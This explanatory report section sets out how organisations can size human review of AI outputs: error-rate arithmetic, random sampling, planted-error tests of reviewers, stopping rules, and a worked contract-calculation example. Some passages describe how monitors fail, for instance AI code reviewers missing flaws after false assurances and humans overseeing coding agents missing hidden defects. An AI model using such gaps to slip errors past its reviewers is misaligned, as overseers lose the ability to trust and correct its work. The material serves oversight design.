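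Some general rules could still apply when an organisation compresses a model. The State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) include a testing plan with pass and fail criteria, and a monitoring plan that states which model changes require new tests. For public-facing uses, the agency must also publish the model's name and version and keep a log of notable updates. Replacing 16-bit weights with 4-bit ones looks like such a change, but the document does not mention precision. An agency could easily list the same model name before and after compression.

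The AI Act has no separate rule on quantisation, but Article 15 requires developers to state the accuracy of a high-risk system in its instructions. A figure measured at full precision could be badly wrong for a 3-bit version, so the requirement gives companies a reason to test the version they will supply.

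## Deciding how much human checking is enough

Most review rules name a responsible person but don't set a target for how many errors that person must catch. An organisation can work out its own target if it knows how often its model is wrong, what share of the errors its reviewers catch, and how much harm a missed error does.

### What review leaves behind

If a share e of outputs is wrong and reviewers correct a share c of the errors, the share still wrong after review is:

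e(1 − c)

If the model's error rate (e) is 10 per cent and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors (c), 4 per cent of outputs are still wrong after review. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 start out wrong, and reviewers correct 60 of them and approve the other 40. Either halving the model's error rate or raising the catch rate to 80 per cent would reduce the remaining errors to 2 per cent of outputs. A firm can therefore compare the cost of a better model with the cost of better review.

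To catch an error, someone has to look at the output, notice the error and correct it properly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of mistakes in US food-assistance payments, varies these steps separately. When reviewers relied on AI flags alone, 17 jurisdictions reached the error target if the AI flagged only 60 per cent of detectable errors. The number was also 17 if people corrected only 60 per cent of the real errors flagged. Perfect flagging raised it to 21. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised it to 24 or more in all these scenarios. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they are a good reason to check some outputs that the software does not flag.

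Two models with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, humans had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. A plausible explanation is that the uncertainty signals from the system needing less review were more accurate at identifying its errors.

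### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer who independently catches 60 per cent of the remaining errors would cut them from 4 to 1.6 per cent of outputs. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose reviewers catch 90 per cent of easy errors and 30 per cent of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each reviewer working alone would still catch 60 per cent of errors, but 2.5 per cent of outputs would be wrong after both had checked them.

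The gain shrinks further if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and checks less carefully. If the second reviewer catches only 20 per cent of the errors the first missed, 3.2 per cent of outputs remain wrong.

An experiment in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) supports this concern. Language models looked for security flaws in code, using notes from an analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that a safety check was present. These false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposed problem and find that it wasn't there. Checking each note separately regained 12 points for one model, but another model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant. People may behave differently, but the physicians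 and radiologists described earlier also followed wrong advice.

It therefore makes sense to hide the first verdict from the second reviewer and have them use a different method. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI reviewers on them. The best caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven that every reviewer missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of altering it. He did not count false alarms, so the study does not show how much extra work pooling the reviews would create.

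AI reviewers also duplicate one another's criticisms more often than human reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for pairs of human reviewers.

### What a clean sample shows

For large batches, people can check a random sample. If 5 per cent of outputs were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 correct ones in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. Finding no errors in 59 randomly chosen outputs therefore supports, at 95 per cent confidence, an error rate below 5 per cent. To rule out an error rate of q, the sample size must be at least:

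n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

| Error rate to rule out | Outputs to check, all correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One error in 59 outputs raises the upper limit on the error rate to 7.8 per cent. It takes 93 outputs with no more than one error to support a rate below 5 per cent.

Sampling suits repetitive work such as extracting invoice totals, where one model does the same task thousands of times and no single error would be disastrous. If the sample contains errors, the organisation can hold back the batch and check all of it. But if 80 totals in a batch of 2,000 are wrong, a sample of 59 still has about a 9 per cent chance of containing no errors, and checking that sample would leave all 80 uncorrected.

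For a single consequential document, such as a contract, someone has to check every figure that matters. Sampling is the wrong method here because even if 59 sampled contracts were all correct, nearly one contract in 20 could still be wrong, and the next one may have an unusual clause.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the sample. If they catch only 60 per cent, finding no errors in 59 outputs supports only the conclusion that the error rate is below about 8 per cent. Beck and colleagues found a catch rate of 31 per cent for errors that reviewers needed to know the rules to spot, and at that rate the limit rises to about 16 per cent. A larger sample can compensate for a low catch rate if that rate is known, but not for errors that reviewers never recognise.

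### When another minute of checking pays

Each extra minute of checking tends to find fewer errors than the last. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an independent researcher's preprint, uses a model from search theory to work out when to stop. It assumes that each draft has at most one important error and that a reviewer takes m minutes on average to find it. If the error takes F minutes to fix now and costs L minutes later, checking pays until the chance that an error remains has fallen to:

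m / (L − F)

At that point, another minute of checking saves one minute of later work on average. If m is 5 minutes, F is 10 minutes and L is 600 minutes, the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85 per cent. A reviewer whose drafts are wrong 10 per cent of the time should then check each one for 5 × ln(10/0.85) minutes, or about 12 minutes.

Under this model, a more accurate language model saves checking time because the reviewer reaches the stopping point sooner, but it does not reduce the errors that get through unless its own error rate is below the threshold. Making errors quicker to find lowers the threshold, so fewer errors get through.

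The formula overestimates reviewers who lack the necessary knowledge, because it assumes they would find any error if they looked for long enough. In the training-course example, a manager who didn't know the VAT rule would miss the error however long they looked.

Reviewers also need a realistic idea of the model's error rate. Lijo tested an AI reviewer on short briefs with nine figures each. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. When they gave the true rate, it let none through.

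### Measures that help reviewers

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer, for example by asking them to commit to their own answer first. *AI Watchdog* (2026), summarising earlier experiments on single decisions, reports that this reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. People may resist it, though. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which users often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

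Explanations can help when they make checking cheap. Across five studies with 731 participants, *AI Watchdog* reports, they reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. The layout of a solution matters too. Nguyen (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared ways of presenting mathematical solutions:

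| Presentation | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning trace | 73.5% |
| Interactive version of the trace | 80.6% |
| Interactive program | 82.5% |
| Interactive graph of the steps | 85.6% |

The graph cut missed errors from 26.5 to 14.4 per cent, but a clearer display does not always improve accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that listed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Part of the difference may be that mathematical solutions have definite right answers, whereas in the agent study people's ideas of a correct result could change during the task.

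For calculations, committing to an answer first means recalculating independently. A rough estimate is quicker, but it would not have exposed the £24 error in the training-course example. In the procedure from *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), developed around an organic chemistry case, the checker works out the answer separately, recomputes quantities from the inputs and finds where the two solutions diverge. The evidence for checking against something outside the output is mostly indirect. In a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, participants were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of tests that could have revealed them. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*, describes a court case in which lawyers compared an AI-generated transcript with an independent one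 and found 39 discrepancies.

Evidence from daily work is scarce for all these measures. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks, so an organisation should expect its own results to differ.

### Planting errors to measure reviewers

An organisation can measure its catch rate by planting errors in already verified outputs and mixing those outputs into reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate, c, is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 45 to 74 per cent. If the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, between 2.6 and 5.5 per cent of outputs would still be wrong after review. Forty planted errors are enough to reveal a serious weakness, but too few to confirm that reviewers meet a precise target.

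The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, including missing exceptions and calculations that apply the wrong rule. Someone who finds swapped digits may still miss an omitted clause. For this reason, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) ties its measure of checking ability to a specified error. The organisation should also count correct outputs that reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100 per cent on planted errors. It must keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before release.

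Reviewers who know about a test may take more care than usual. *Known Good, Known Bad* therefore compares neutral instructions with an explicit request to audit the output.

The tests need repeating because people can lose skills when software does the work for them. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4 per cent of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes might explain part of the fall. An organisation whose reviewers normally rely on software flags should also test those reviewers without the flags.

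### The problem of false assurance

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that people often can't do the oversight the policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies give agencies a false sense of security, help to justify faulty systems, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He proposes relying mainly on institutional oversight instead. The *Financial Times* also quotes him as saying that overseers have many cases and tight schedules, which makes oversight harder in practice (Ford School, 2025).

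Suppose a department's staff get 3 per cent of calculations wrong. The department switches to a model that gets 10 per cent wrong and adds reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the errors. The error rate rises to 4 per cent, even though a reviewer now signs every calculation. If nobody measures the catch rate, the signatures make the new process look safer than the old one.

Later work accepts much of this criticism but still supports human review. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed and sets out conditions under which oversight can work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) agrees that merely having overseers can create an illusion of control. It calls for ways to measure how effective they are, but adds that legal requirements are hard to turn into tests. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers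 have enough time, expertise, evidence and authority to judge independently.

Green's objection is strongest where reviewers can't find out whether an output is right, for example when a system predicts whether someone will commit a crime. A contract calculation is easier to check because a competent person can redo it from the contract. Review can therefore be effective, but someone still has to redo the calculation, and the organisation has to measure how often reviewers catch errors.

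### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Review takes up skilled people's time, and a model can produce work faster than they can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

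| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

On these figures, the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same developers.

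The study only partly supports the claim that checking consumes the time saved. Output per developer roughly doubled, but the company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, showing no sign of a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects, and that the company was an unusually favourable case because it had unlimited AI budgets.

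Time savings can be much smaller when people review everything. According to Lijo, OpenAI announced that frontier models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test about 100 times faster than experts. In the underlying paper, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast once an expert had reviewed the output and redone the failures. At that rate, a 100-minute task would take 72 to 89 minutes.

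A tool that saves time on each task can still lose time overall if it lets more errors through. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task gives the amount of time each extra error can waste before the saving is gone. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks. The result is 18/0.03 = 600 minutes, so the tool saves time overall only if an undetected error wastes less than ten hours.

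### Illustration: a firm that drafts contract calculations

In this invented example, a firm runs an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights on its own machine to draft contract calculations. On past calculations with known answers, 8 per cent of the model's results were wrong. Reviewers take 5 minutes on average to find an error and 10 minutes to fix it. The firm sorts the outputs by the cost of an undetected error and applies Lijo's formula.

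| Level and example | Cost of a late error | Check if error rate exceeds | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: rough price comparison for an internal meeting | 1 hour | 10% | None |
| Medium: monthly charge under a standard contract | 10 hours | 0.85% | 11 minutes |
| High: termination fee in a contract dispute | 100 hours | 0.08% | 23 minutes |

The firm labels low-level results as unchecked so nobody copies them into a contract. An employee checks 59 of them at random each month to see whether the error rate is rising, since 8 per cent is close to the 10 per cent limit.

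At the medium level, software recalculates every charge from the firm's contract database, and a person resolves any mismatch. If this catches 90 per cent of the errors, 0.8 per cent of charges remain wrong, just under the limit. To test that assumption, a reviewer compares 59 of the charges that passed with the signed contracts each month. The reviewer would need 352 correct results in a row, or six months of samples without an error, to support an error rate below 0.85 per cent.

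At the high level, someone works out the figure from the contract before seeing the model's answer. Suppose a customer leaves with 15 months remaining at £2,500 a month, and the termination fee is 40 per cent of the remaining charges. The model correctly calculates 15 × £2,500 × 0.4 = £15,000 but misses a clause that caps the fee at £12,000. Recalculating from the terms in the model's trace would confirm the wrong amount, while a person who starts with the contract can find the cap. For the largest sums, a second person does the same without seeing either result. The model saves little time at this level, so the firm might reasonably stop using it for these calculations.

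*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the amount of human checking depends on the stakes. People approve each case above a certain value, handle exceptions at the next level down, and review overall performance for the rest. Approval also has to apply to a specific version of the document. In a Florida case that Hopkins describes, a lawyer said he had removed invented legal authorities from an AI draft, but the uncorrected version was filed.

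The firm tests again whenever one of the following changes:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The model | Error rate for each type of output, the kinds of error, automatic detectors, and reviewers' catch rate on any new kind of error |
| Number of bits, compression method or its sample text | The same tests, comparing old and new answers question by question |
| Software that runs the model, length limit or randomness setting | Past calculations, including whether each reasoning trace finishes |
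| Contract template or legal rule | Recalculation formulas and reviewers' knowledge of the new rule |

The count of clean samples restarts at zero when the model or its compression changes, because the earlier results came from a different version. If a 3-bit version doubled the error rate to 16 per cent, low-level results would need individual checks, and 1.6 per cent of medium-level charges would still be wrong after recalculation.

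The firm also keeps the old model file and records the exact version and settings behind each result. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) could not separate the effects of different settings from changes over time, because its tests used a model name that did not fix the version and the repeat runs took place about five months later. A firm with the model on its own machine can avoid that problem by running the old and new files on the same calculations on the same day.
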